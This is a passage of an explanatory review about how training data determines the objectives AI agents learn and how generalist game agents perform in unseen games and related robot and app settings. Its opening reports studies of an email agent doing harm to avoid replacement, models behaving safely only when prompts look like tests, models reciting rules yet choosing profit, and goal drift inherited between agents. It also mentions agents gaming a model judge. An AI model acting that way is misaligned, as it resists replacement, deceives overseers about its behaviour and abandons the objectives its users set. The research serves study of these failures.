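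In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately used fine-tuning data that fit more than one objective. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations about cheese, with preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, a stage known as midtraining, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

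Li and colleagues also used midtraining on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could try to prevent this by doing harm. Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, so the improvement carried over to a quite different setting.

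It may not take much to make an agent pursue the intended objective instead. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models chose ships for trading runs. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

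Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut those figures to 13% and 46%. In CoinRun, 2% of levels also had a large effect. When nearly all the data are neutral between two objectives, the few examples that favour one can determine which the agent learns, so a few careless examples could have as much effect as a few well-chosen ones.

The change was also hard to detect by questioning the model. In ordinary conversation, the charter model that had switched to pursuing profit showed about as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as the one that hadn't. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then made the profitable choice anyway. Compliance was also weak for rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining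 raised it from 19% to 53% in the largest model.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a cue more like the yellow line. The researchers deliberately built a loophole into training by letting a prompt's writing style reveal whether it was a test. Models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely otherwise.

An agent can also lose track of an objective stated in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found some drift in every model tested over long episodes, partly because the models tended to continue patterns in their own earlier actions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift in which a temporary subgoal takes over, more like the keys and chests example. One agent,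 whose job was to verify answers, put so much weight on accepting only answers beyond doubt that it held up the overall task.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the earlier tests with newer models, mostly from 2025. The agent manages a fund and has to maximise profit while under pressure from messages to favour companies with low emissions. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But several drifted too when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and among all the models tested only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In one version, the agent had to minimise emissions first and then maximise profit. Most models that took over after the switch recognised the new objective and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the old green holdings despite instructions in the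 prompt to use the whole budget.

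## How generalist game agents perform in games they were not trained on

A new game can change the graphics, layout, rules, menus and objective all at once, whereas moving the coin in CoinRun changes only one thing about a familiar game. Generalist game agents are the most direct attempt at a policy that can handle all these changes, and researchers test them by leaving whole games out of training. Some researchers test the agent zero-shot, while others first fine-tune it on hours of recordings from the new game, so two results on "unseen games" may not be comparable.

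### From the screen to the keyboard

Most of these agents play the way a person does, by looking at the screen and pressing buttons, so one network can play both Minecraft and Goat Simulator 3 without an interface built specifically for either game.

The agent in *SIMA 2* is a typical generalist game agent. It receives video frames and an instruction in words, but no hidden information from the game, such as coordinates. It writes a short text in a fixed format, which a simple program turns into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. It can also write down its reasoning before it acts, or answer the user.

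Training is mostly behaviour cloning. Each recording contains the frames $o_t$ and the player's actions $a_t$, and for agents that follow instructions it also contains the instruction $g$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, g),$$

which is small when the network gives a high probability to whatever the person did next.

Ordinary gameplay recordings don't include instructions, so DeepMind had people supply them. In one arrangement, a person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In another, one person watched the screen and gave live instructions while a second person carried them out. This is slower, but the instruction comes before the action and causes it. A Gemini model also added reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of good recordings. After behaviour cloning, the agent trained by reinforcement learning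 on tasks whose success a program could check.

Many recent agents start from a pre-trained vision-language model. DeepMind's SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, so it understood only the words that appeared in its gameplay annotations. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini. It can follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay data were in English. It also responds to a picture of an axe followed by a picture of a tree as a request to chop down a tree.

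Pre-training alone did not teach Gemini to play well. DeepMind also ran ordinary Gemini models on SIMA 2's ten training environments, after considerable work on the prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model in 7.0%. Learning to play also weakened some of the model's other abilities. The finished SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the Gemini model it started from on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. DeepMind describes these losses as modest, and they are small compared with the collapse other groups have found after training on actions alone.

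Two systems from 2022 established the basic approach. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning and stacking blocks with a robot arm. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained one network on recordings from 41 Atari games. Both groups held some tasks out but fine-tuned the network on each of them before scoring it, so neither experiment showed an agent playing a new game without first training on it. The Atari network learned five new games better than a network trained from scratch. The benefit of Gato's earlier training varied by task, and there was none in Boxing, the held-out Atari game.

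### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

DeepMind trained SIMA 2 in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Space Engineers. It kept two other games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of both the training recordings and the reinforcement learning, and tested the agent on them zero-shot.

ASKA and Minecraft test different things. ASKA is a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably included little about it. Minecraft, by contrast, has many guides and videos online, so an agent that has never played it may still have learned that a furnace needs fuel, and the test shows whether it can act on that knowledge. DeepMind ran 50 combat, harvesting and crafting tasks from the Minecraft benchmark MineDojo, each from 15 different starting conditions.

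SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's in both ASKA and Minecraft. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, it completed only two of the 50 kinds of task, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed 26, including collecting coal and fighting skeletons. These counts measure the variety of each agent's skills but not their reliability, since an agent can complete a task from one starting point and fail it from most others.

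One comparison suggests that the improvement came from Gemini's pre-training. The training games contained campfires, but SIMA 1 struggled to find one in ASKA, where they look different. SIMA 2 looked around, noted that something in the distance might be a campfire, walked over to it and reported that it had arrived. Both agents had learned to walk towards things, but SIMA 2 could also recognise a kind of campfire it had never seen in a game, very likely because Gemini's pre-training had included many pictures of fires.

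DeepMind then recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. DeepMind concluded from this that SIMA 2's initial ability in a new game is approaching that of a human newcomer.

The human scores are low partly because the tasks had time limits. People more often ran out of time, while the agents more often failed because they explored badly, and DeepMind warns against reading much into the direct comparison. The timing of the test matters even more, because people were tested when they were at their worst. Within two or three tasks, a newcomer had learned the game's mechanics and layout, and DeepMind no longer counted them as new to it. SIMA 2's weights stay fixed during the test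 and its memory covers only a short stretch of play, so a person who matched the agent on the first task could be far ahead of it an hour later.

ASKA and Minecraft also partly resemble the training games, since all of them involve gathering resources, building and fighting in an open world. The Gunk is less similar. It is a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a hand-held suction device, a tool that none of the training games has. When the screen showed the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD", SIMA 2 worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button. Commercial games often teach their controls through prompts like these, and an agent that can read can use them without any training on the game. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a researcher telling it what to do along the way, so the test shows that it could carry out unfamiliar steps but doesn't show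 whether it could have progressed through the game on its own.

### Practising without human recordings

An agent that does poorly in a new game can try to improve by practising there. SIMA 2 does this with two additional Gemini models, one to set tasks and one to judge the results.

1. The task setter looks at the current situation and proposes something the agent could probably achieve, such as picking up some sticks.
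2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. The judge watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score also falls if the agent does a lot of unnecessary things.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

To measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks, DeepMind first fixed a set of tasks in ASKA. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. The same kind of Gemini judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores. DeepMind had adjusted the judge's instructions to match human preferences, but an agent trained against a judge may still learn to earn high scores in ways that a person would not count as success.

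A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The agent practised again, this time with a task setter that could choose tasks freely and concentrate on weak skills, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. Researchers then gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

After this practice, ASKA is no longer a held-out game for SIMA 2, but the experiments show that the agent can learn a new game without recordings of humans playing it.

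DeepMind had SIMA 2 practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds, and then tested it in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Its scores in the cities often rose by 25 points or more, and it also improved on most of the tasks in nature. Nearly all the tasks involved finding and reaching something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop, so the test shows that the agent got better at navigating places that look different, but not that it learned to handle new rules.

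### NitroGen and the meaning of a 52% gain

SIMA 2 depends on recordings that DeepMind paid people to make, under licence from the games' developers. Recordings of play are plentiful online, but they rarely show which buttons the player pressed. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that do. Some players, originally those who compete to finish games quickly, put a small picture of a gamepad in the corner of their videos that lights up the buttons they press. The researchers trained a network to read this picture. It identified the state of the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, and was somewhat less accurate about the joysticks.

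This gave them 71,000 hours of video with actions attached. They kept only stretches in which the player was acting at least half of the time, because a network trained on all of the video learned to do nothing too often. That left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The hours are spread unevenly across the games. Only 91 contributed more than 100 hours each, and 15 of those contributed more than 1,000.

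Magne and colleagues covered the gamepad picture in every training video because a network could otherwise have learned to copy it, much as with the crouching icon in the stealth game described earlier.

NitroGen is simpler than SIMA 2. It has about 500 million parameters, takes no instructions and looks at one frame at a time. From that frame it produces the next 16 gamepad actions together, using a method called flow matching. Training takes a real sequence of actions $a$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, mixes them as

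$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau a,$$

and teaches the network to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction that leads from the noise to the real actions. During play, the network starts from pure noise and moves in the predicted direction in 16 small steps. This helps when people respond to the same screen in different ways. Suppose half of the recorded players dodge a boulder to the left and half to the right. A network that learned the average joystick position would run straight on into the boulder. One that starts from random noise can go left on some occasions and right on others.

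Without any fine-tuning, NitroGen completed a fair share of tasks in a range of 2D and 3D games. Those games could also appear in its training videos, so the result shows that it can play many kinds of games, but not that it can play new ones. It did about as well in games that generate new levels for each attempt as in games with fixed layouts that it might have memorised. This is encouraging evidence that it can generalise to new levels, which the early Procgen agents failed to do.

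To test NitroGen on new games, Magne and colleagues trained it on everything except one game, then fine-tuned it on a limited number of recordings from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings, with the same amount of computing. They did this for two games, which they describe only by type. In a 3D action role-playing game, the pre-trained network completed 25% more than the other network on average across different amounts of data. In a roguelike seen from above at an angle, it completed 10% more. (Roguelikes generate new levels for each attempt and usually make the player start again after dying.) The researchers think the gain was larger in the first game because the training videos include many more games like it.

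The most widely quoted gain, 52%, comes from combat tasks in the action game when only 30 hours of recordings were available. The gain was 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks that depend on game-specific mechanics. These gains are relative to the performance of a network trained from scratch, so if that network won 25% of its fights, a 52% gain would bring the pre-trained one to 38%, not 77%.

In the first version of the paper's abstract, the 52% figure comes straight after the words "transfers effectively to unseen games", so readers could easily mistake it for a zero-shot score. In the conference version's abstract, Magne and colleagues begin the sentence with "When fine-tuned".

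The difference between 52% and 5% is probably the study's most informative result. Dodging and attacking work in much the same way in many action games, so the network could reuse what it had already learned about them. It had to learn mechanics unique to one game from scratch, using the 30 hours of recordings. The Script2Play policies were similarly limited to the kinds of skill they had practised.

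### Unfamiliar web games

Small browser games are convenient for testing zero-shot play because there are thousands of them and they load quickly. Wang, Li and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained Game-TARS, an agent that uses only the keyboard and mouse, on about 20,000 hours of data from computer use and games. They found that in 3D web games it had not trained on, it performed close to the level of people who were also new to the games.

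The Game-TARS scores in those games are the best of five attempts. An agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts will succeed at least once in five with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67,$$

if the attempts are independent. A best-of-five score is a reasonable measure of what an agent is sometimes able to do. Someone who wants to know how it will do the first time needs the average instead.

*Game2Player* (2026) provides the clearest numbers so far. It developed training games and a player together, starting from a model with 9 billion parameters, and tested the player on PlayerBench, 50 games kept out of training. These include chess, a card-matching game, the platform game Celeste Classic 2, and Kingdom Rush, in which the player builds towers to stop an army. The score is the player's average progress towards each objective, as a fraction of the progress needed to complete it.

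| Player | Average progress on the 50 games | Did the game wait for the player? |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model before training | 14.3% | yes |
| 9B model after training | 31.2% | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | yes |
| People playing for the first time | 69.4% | no |

The 9B model more than doubled its progress in games it had not practised, which is good evidence that something it learned was useful beyond its training games. But the progress score gives credit for unfinished tasks, and the trained model finished only 15.0% of all tasks. On GameWorld, the browser games also used to test Player-1, it made 53.1% progress and finished 29.4% of tasks. Luo and colleagues noticed that game agents in general often get closer to an objective without reaching it, even when the game stops while they think. In many games the last part is the hardest, so an agent at 50% progress may be much less than half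 as good as one at 100%.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, made twice as much progress as the smaller model trained specifically to play. This makes DeepMind's 2025 conclusion look too strong, at least for small games that wait for the player. DeepMind had concluded from the single-digit scores of its untuned Gemini models that skilled play does not emerge from pre-training on text and images and must be trained explicitly. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over the specially trained Script2Play policy in Minecraft is further evidence against that conclusion. Training on games still improves a small model a lot, as the first two rows of the table show, and only small models can respond quickly enough to play at normal speed.

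GPT-6.1 Sol also came within seven points of the 15 people who played PlayerBench for the first time. The comparison favours the model, because the game paused for it while people had to play in real time. Pausing makes little difference in chess or in matching cards, but it removes most of the difficulty of a platform game. The scores therefore don't show how the model would compare with people if both played in real time.

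### Full-length commercial games

Browser games last minutes, but a big-budget commercial game can take twenty or more hours and require players to follow a story, learn maps and manage equipment. ByteDance's Lumine was the first agent to make real progress in such games without training on them. *Lumine* (2025) describes a vision-language model that takes in five frames per second, sends keyboard and mouse actions thirty times per second, and writes out its reasoning only when necessary. It trained in Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy game, and finished the game's five-hour opening story about as efficiently as a person.

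Lumine then played two other games with no fine-tuning. It completed missions lasting 100 minutes in Wuthering Waves and the whole first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which took five hours. Both games resemble Genshin Impact. Wuthering Waves is also an open-world action game and plays much like it, while Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer, has similar menus and also marks the next destination on the screen. Its combat is turn-based, though, so the agent had to handle a different way of fighting. No agent trained in a single game had previously carried its skills through hours of another one, but the result is little evidence of how Lumine would perform in games with other conventions.

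*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) extended the training to more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. The new agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. It played in real time on a single consumer graphics card that was also running the game. The average player needs about 27 hours, according to figures in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). No earlier agent had completed the main story of a modern game of this scale.

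That game was in the training data, though. Lumine 2 faced two kinds of generalisation test. In the first, it finished the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that it had not trained on. An expansion is a smaller step than a new game. Phantom Liberty adds a district, characters and missions but keeps the controls, menus, weapons and most of the rules, so the layout and objectives are new while the dynamics are mostly the same. The test was still demanding, because the agent had to follow an unfamiliar plot for hours and could not do so by replaying what people did in the recordings.

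The second kind used whole games that were absent from training, such as Honkai: Star Rail and the sword-fighting game Phantom Blade Zero. Faisal counts 14 unseen games among the 35 in the evaluation, and Zou describes the result as hours of meaningful progress. This is the widest zero-shot test of long commercial games so far, but the agent's performance is hard to quantify because, as Faisal points out, the published results omit the success rate for each game and the number of retries. Zou's description could fit an agent that advances steadily for three hours or one that dies forty times on the way.

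The expansion and the unseen titles are also only partly new to Lumine 2. It starts from Qwen3.5-9B, which was trained on a large body of text that probably includes reviews and walkthroughs of popular games. Holding a game out of the recordings ensures that the agent has never practised it, but its training text may still have described the game. This hardly matters to someone who wants an agent that can play, since people use guides too, but it makes it harder to tell whether the agent worked out a game's rules for itself.

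*SIMA 2*, from 2025, still listed precise keyboard and mouse control as an open problem. In Zou's analysis, Lumine 2's recurring failures came mostly from two other weaknesses: memory for what it had seen and done, and in-context learning, which means picking up something new from recent experience without any change to the weights.

Lumine 2 remembers the last 24 seconds of play in detail and keeps a record of several further minutes, mainly as notes of its own earlier reasoning. It therefore loses much of what happens in a twenty-hour story-driven game. If a character mentions in the first hour that a door opens only at night, a person who reaches the door in the third hour may remember this, but an agent with a few minutes of memory can only keep trying to open it. It may also search a building again fifteen minutes after first searching it.

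NitroGen, by contrast, found that giving the network more than one past frame didn't help. The two findings are compatible because NitroGen used only tasks that lasted a few minutes at most and whose opening screen showed what to do. Memory starts to matter when the right action depends on something no longer on the screen, which rarely happens in short tasks.

### Can AI play a new game?

In 2026, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, and several co-authors argued that AI cannot yet play a new game. People can usually sit down and start playing an unfamiliar game, so this would be a striking gap in systems that can write a game's code.

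Generalist agents can now make progress in games they were not trained on. SIMA 2 gathered resources the first time it played ASKA, Lumine played Honkai: Star Rail for five hours, and GPT-6.1 Sol got most of the way through a typical unfamiliar browser game. Honkai: Star Rail is arguably too similar to Genshin Impact, which Lumine had trained on, to count as new, but people also rely on games they already know. A person who had never held a controller would do badly at Phantom Blade Zero too.

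The more modest claim that no AI plays new games as well as a person is better supported. The closest result is GPT-6.1 Sol's 62.7% against 69.4% for people, but the game had to pause for the model. DeepMind's comparison was also close, but it cut off the human players after their first attempt. No agent described here has matched ordinary newcomers across a wide range of unfamiliar games at normal speed, with no limit on how long either side could play.

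The part of the claim about learning has held up best. The agents are weakest at learning a new mechanic the way people do, by trying it a few times, seeing what happens and then using it. NitroGen's earlier training helped very little with mechanics peculiar to one game, and Lumine 2's failures come largely from not learning during play. SIMA 2 did master ASKA's crafting menu, but through repeated rounds of training that changed its weights, whereas a person would need a few minutes of clicking around. Most of the games in these tests also have prompts, markers and familiar conventions that show players what to do, so an agent can get a long way without discovering anything. Games that deliberately don't explain their rules, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, test the ability to learn new mechanics more directly.

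There is also little evidence for whole genres. NitroGen's videos are mostly of action games played with a gamepad, and its designers expect it to do worse at strategy and simulation games, which depend on planning. The long games that Lumine played are nearly all adventures in which the player controls one character or a small party and follows a marked path through a story. An agent that can finish Cyberpunk 2077 might still be unable to run a railway company or a medieval kingdom in a game where a bad decision can take hours to show its effects and the next objective is never marked on the screen.

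## How much the variety of training data matters

NitroGen learned from more than 1,000 games and Lumine 2 from 134, but neither project shows how much the number of games mattered. Adding games to the training data also adds hours of play, and the extra hours alone might make the agent better.

Besides the total hours of training data, it matters how many distinct environments the data covers and how much their rules differ. A thousand hours of Minecraft is the same amount of play as ten hours each of a hundred games, but it covers only one game. A hundred shooters cover a narrower range of rules than a hundred games that include chess, racing and farming.

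*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction between adding recordings of play, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules. It argues that more experience in one fixed environment cannot replace experience in more environments. Experiments can test this if they change one quantity at a time.

### What a fair test holds fixed

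Suppose a collection covers $N$ environments with $h$ hours of play from each. Its total length is

$$H = N \times h,$$

so $N$ cannot rise while both $H$ and $h$ stay the same. Going from 10 games to 100 at ten hours each turns 100 hours into 1,000, and any improvement might come from the extra 900 hours. Holding the total at 100 hours avoids this problem but leaves one hour per game, which may be too little to learn any of them. A fixed total suits someone with a limited recording budget, while fixed hours per game suit someone deciding whether to keep collecting.

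Repetition complicates the comparison further, because if every model trains for the same number of updates, a model with less data goes over it more often. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test on a network that generates a game's next frames from the player's actions. Each version trained for 100,000 updates on a different amount of recorded play. With less than about 50 hours of play, image quality and responsiveness to the player's actions both collapsed. Above 50 hours, image quality levelled off while responsiveness kept improving. Because the larger collections were also repeated less, the experiment cannot show whether the network gained from new material or suffered from seeing old material too often.

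A smaller amount of one kind of play may also train an agent better than a larger amount of another. *Game2Player* compared recordings of vision-language models playing games with recordings of programs playing them. On PlayerBench, 190,000 examples from the models raised a 4-billion-parameter player from 12.7% to 25.1% progress, while 1.37 million examples from the programs raised it only to 17.3%. The models had played paused games from screenshots, which is also how PlayerBench tests players. On GameWorld, the programs' recordings worked best, probably because their precisely timed key presses carried over to new games.

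Differences in rules are the hardest of these quantities to measure. To check that a puzzle rule in WITNESS is new, Ning and colleagues' generator removes the rule and recounts the valid paths, keeping the rule only if more paths become valid. It also compares each rule with those already in the collection. Another board under an old rule counts only as a new level. Most game collections have no such check, so researchers have to judge which games are similar.

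### The study with 120 configurations

The most direct evidence about games comes from *Scaling in Games* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took pre-trained models, continued training them on gameplay, and varied the amount of data, the diversity of the game worlds and the size of the model across 120 configurations. Luo and colleagues summarise the results:

- More data improved performance in the worlds that the training data covered.
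- More diverse worlds improved transfer to related worlds but helped only a little in distant ones.
- Early in training, the models gained skill with the interface, which helped across worlds. Later gains were limited to the training worlds and related ones.

The early phase makes sense because many games use the keyboard and mouse in similar ways. In a typical 3D game, moving the mouse turns the camera and holding W walks forward. A model that learns this from one game can use it in many others. What it learns later, such as which plants are poisonous or how a particular boss attacks, is useful in fewer games.

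This pattern makes it risky to extrapolate from early results. An agent may improve quickly in unseen games early in training only because it is learning the controls. Someone who expects that pace to continue could spend a lot on recordings that only help in the games they come from.

The work is probably the research behind GameScaling, a family of game-playing models. A team including researchers from miHoYo, the developer of Genshin Impact, and university collaborators released the models in October 2026 (TechNode, *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse*, 2026). Kaneko (2026), in *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*, reports that an AI trained on 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not get better at other games. This result probably comes from the same research, so it does not count as independent support. It is still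 striking, because Minecraft offers a wide variety of tasks, including farming, fighting, building and exploring, under one set of rules.

NitroGen's results fit the same pattern, since its earlier training helped much more with combat in a new game than with mechanics specific to that game.

### When training games conflict

Games with different rules can also teach opposite habits. In NS-Shaft, the player steers towards platforms to land on them, while in Cubefield the player steers away from blocks to avoid a crash. The two can look alike on the screen, so a single network trained on both may get contradictory lessons.

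In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with small sets of browser games. Each training game had a scripted teacher that could read the game's internal state. The student was a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that received only screenshots, an instruction and a list of legal actions. It first learned to copy the teachers' play. Then it played the training games itself, and the teachers corrected it where it made a mistake or was unsure.

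Each teacher depends on the internal state of its own game, so the researchers could not run one teacher on another's game to find out which teachers conflict. They used a different method.

1. They train a separate copy of the student on each of the $M$ training games. These copies work from screenshots, so any copy can play any game.
2. They test each copy on every training game, including its own. The cost $C_{g,g'}$ is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the copy trained on game $g$ gives to the correct action in game $g'$.
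3. They average these costs for each copy. A high average means that the correct actions in its own game are hard to work out from the screen, or that what it learned there is wrong elsewhere.
4. They convert the average to $z_g$, the number of standard deviations above the mean for all the copies, and weight each teacher's corrections by

$$\gamma_g = M\,\frac{e^{-\beta z_g}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-\beta z_{g'}}},$$

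where $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights differ. A minimum weight, omitted here, keeps every teacher involved.

If three games have evenly spaced average costs and $\beta = 1$, the weights are about 2.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The student then learns mostly from the teacher whose lessons work best across the training games, and uses no data from the test game.

The table shows zero-shot results on two unseen games.

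| Skill | Training games | Training examples | Unseen game | Successful runs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to act | Boxel Rebound, Stack | 3,911 | GeoDash | 26 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Where to steer | Breakout, NS-Shaft, Cubefield | 2,211 | Doodle Jump | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The other methods included training one model on all the games together and merging the weights of separately trained models. Neither had more than half as many successes in Doodle Jump as the new method. The weighting may not explain the whole difference, because the new method also changes how the model scores its possible actions.

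The new method's advantage in GeoDash depends on the measure. GeoDash and Doodle Jump both come from the browser benchmark that Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GameWorld*, which records progress as well as success. Luo and colleagues point out that on a harder task in each game, the target could not be reached within the 100 steps allowed, so every method failed all 30 runs. On these harder tasks, the new method's best progress in GeoDash was 58.0%, slightly below the best alternative's 59.6%. In Doodle Jump it was still well ahead, with 39.4% against 24.3%.

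A few thousand examples from two or three games were enough here because the researchers chose training games that use the skill the unseen game requires. Script2Play's policies also depended on the skills they had practised. Adding traversal games to their training could make them worse at dodging, just as training on Cubefield might make a model worse at landing on platforms.

### Variety that helps only after further training

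A zero-shot test can miss part of the benefit of varied training. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, WARC, to predict the next frame of ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, which do not explain their rules. WARC learns from recordings of people playing some of the games. In an unseen game, it can keep training after every step on what has just happened.

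The researchers varied the number of games in pre-training and the number of recordings from each. More games led to better predictions only when WARC also trained on the unseen game during the test, so a zero-shot test alone would not have shown the benefit. This suggests that varied pre-training helped the network learn new rules faster but did not teach it the rules themselves.

Even with training during the test, adding games beyond about eight stopped reducing the error on the parts of the screen that change. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact number may not mean much, and a larger network might benefit from more games.

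More variety also does little for a model that lacks some other ability the task requires. When Ning and colleagues told Qwen3.8-27B the rules of their validation puzzles, its score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1 out of 100. A model that struggles to use a rule it has been told would need more than practice at discovering a wider range of rules.

### Robots

Robotics researchers also have to choose between recording more demonstrations in one place and spreading them across many. Lin, Hu and colleagues trained robot arms to copy human demonstrations, varying the number of environments, objects and demonstrations (*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, 2024). Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same environment helped little beyond a certain point.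 Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for the robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in new environments with new objects.

Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.5 (2025) gave a similar result for household chores. After training in about a hundred homes, it did roughly as well in new homes as a version that had also trained in those homes. Homes are related worlds in the game study's sense, because drawers and gravity work the same way in all of them even though layout, furniture and lighting vary.

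More recent robot models often pre-train on video that people record with cameras on their heads, which is cheaper than operating a robot. *HumanScale* (2026) increased the amount of this video from 100 to 5,000 hours before training the model on robot data. The error in the robot's predicted actions followed

$$L = a - b \ln D,$$

where $D$ is the number of hours and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of the video therefore lowered the error by the same amount, $b \ln 2$. The formula fitted unseen tasks even better than familiar ones, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 and 0.86. *HumanScale* attributes the improvement to the diversity of the video, but a larger collection would normally show more activities as well as more hours, so the trend alone cannot confirm that.

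*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) separates the effect of variety from the effect of more hours of data. It compares two series of collections, matched in length and drawn from the same dataset, EgoSuite-Open100K. Only the hours increase in the first series, while the range of tasks and scenes also increases in the second. Every model then goes through the same robot training. Success rose more steeply when variety increased along with the hours.

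The *Open-HumanWAM* experiments also show why the choice of test matters. Success in the standard test conditions was high from the start and stayed high as researchers added video, but it improved in unfamiliar scenes and under randomised conditions. A team that tested only in standard conditions might conclude that the extra video had not helped.

### From desktop games to robots

Recording actions takes much less work in games than on robots. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 14 people record 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. DROID, a robot dataset of comparable size, took 50 people a year.

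Choi and colleagues also used online videos. They trained a network to infer a player's key presses and mouse movements, then used it to label more than 1,000 hours of YouTube gameplay. The network uses what happened both before and after each action, so its task is easier than choosing the action in advance. The version trained on many games did much better on unseen games than versions trained on only one, and it could also adjust to a game's mouse sensitivity from recent examples. This is a fairly direct benefit of variety, though it concerns recognising actions rather than playing.

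The researchers then used 259 hours of the human recordings and the labelled videos to train a 1-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it for robots. It succeeded in 96.6% of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated test of a robot arm, and 83.3% in CANVAS, a navigation test. These scores match or exceed those of some models up to seven times its size. But the models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much the games contributed, let alone how much it helped to use 31 of them.

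*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026) compares two versions of the same base model, one pre-trained on 223 hours from 20 games and one without this pre-training. It fine-tunes both in the same way for each of LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

| LIBERO tasks | Without game pre-training | With game pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.4% | 92.6% |
| Object | 92.0% | 98.8% |
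| Goal | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Long | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| Average | 85.9% | 90.6% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the tasks that vary the arrangement or type of objects. On the tasks that vary the goal, the difference was one episode out of 500. Practice in games may have helped the model see where things are and move towards them, without helping it much to decide what to do when the goal changes. However, the comparison tests the whole pre-training method, so it cannot separate the effect of the game recordings from the effect of how the model learned from them.

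### Agents that use apps

*Terrarium* (2026) is another test of whether more environments help, this time for software assistants. It generated simulated apps and used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on 35, 70, 140 or 275 of them. Each larger set contained all of the smaller ones, so the comparison depends less on which apps happened to be in each set.

The table gives scores on two outside benchmarks. τ²-bench tests customer service agents, and AppWorld tests agents that complete everyday tasks through apps.

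| App worlds in training | τ²-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5 | 11.6 |
| 35 | 47.1 | 19.7 |
| 275 | 56.8 | 23.8 |

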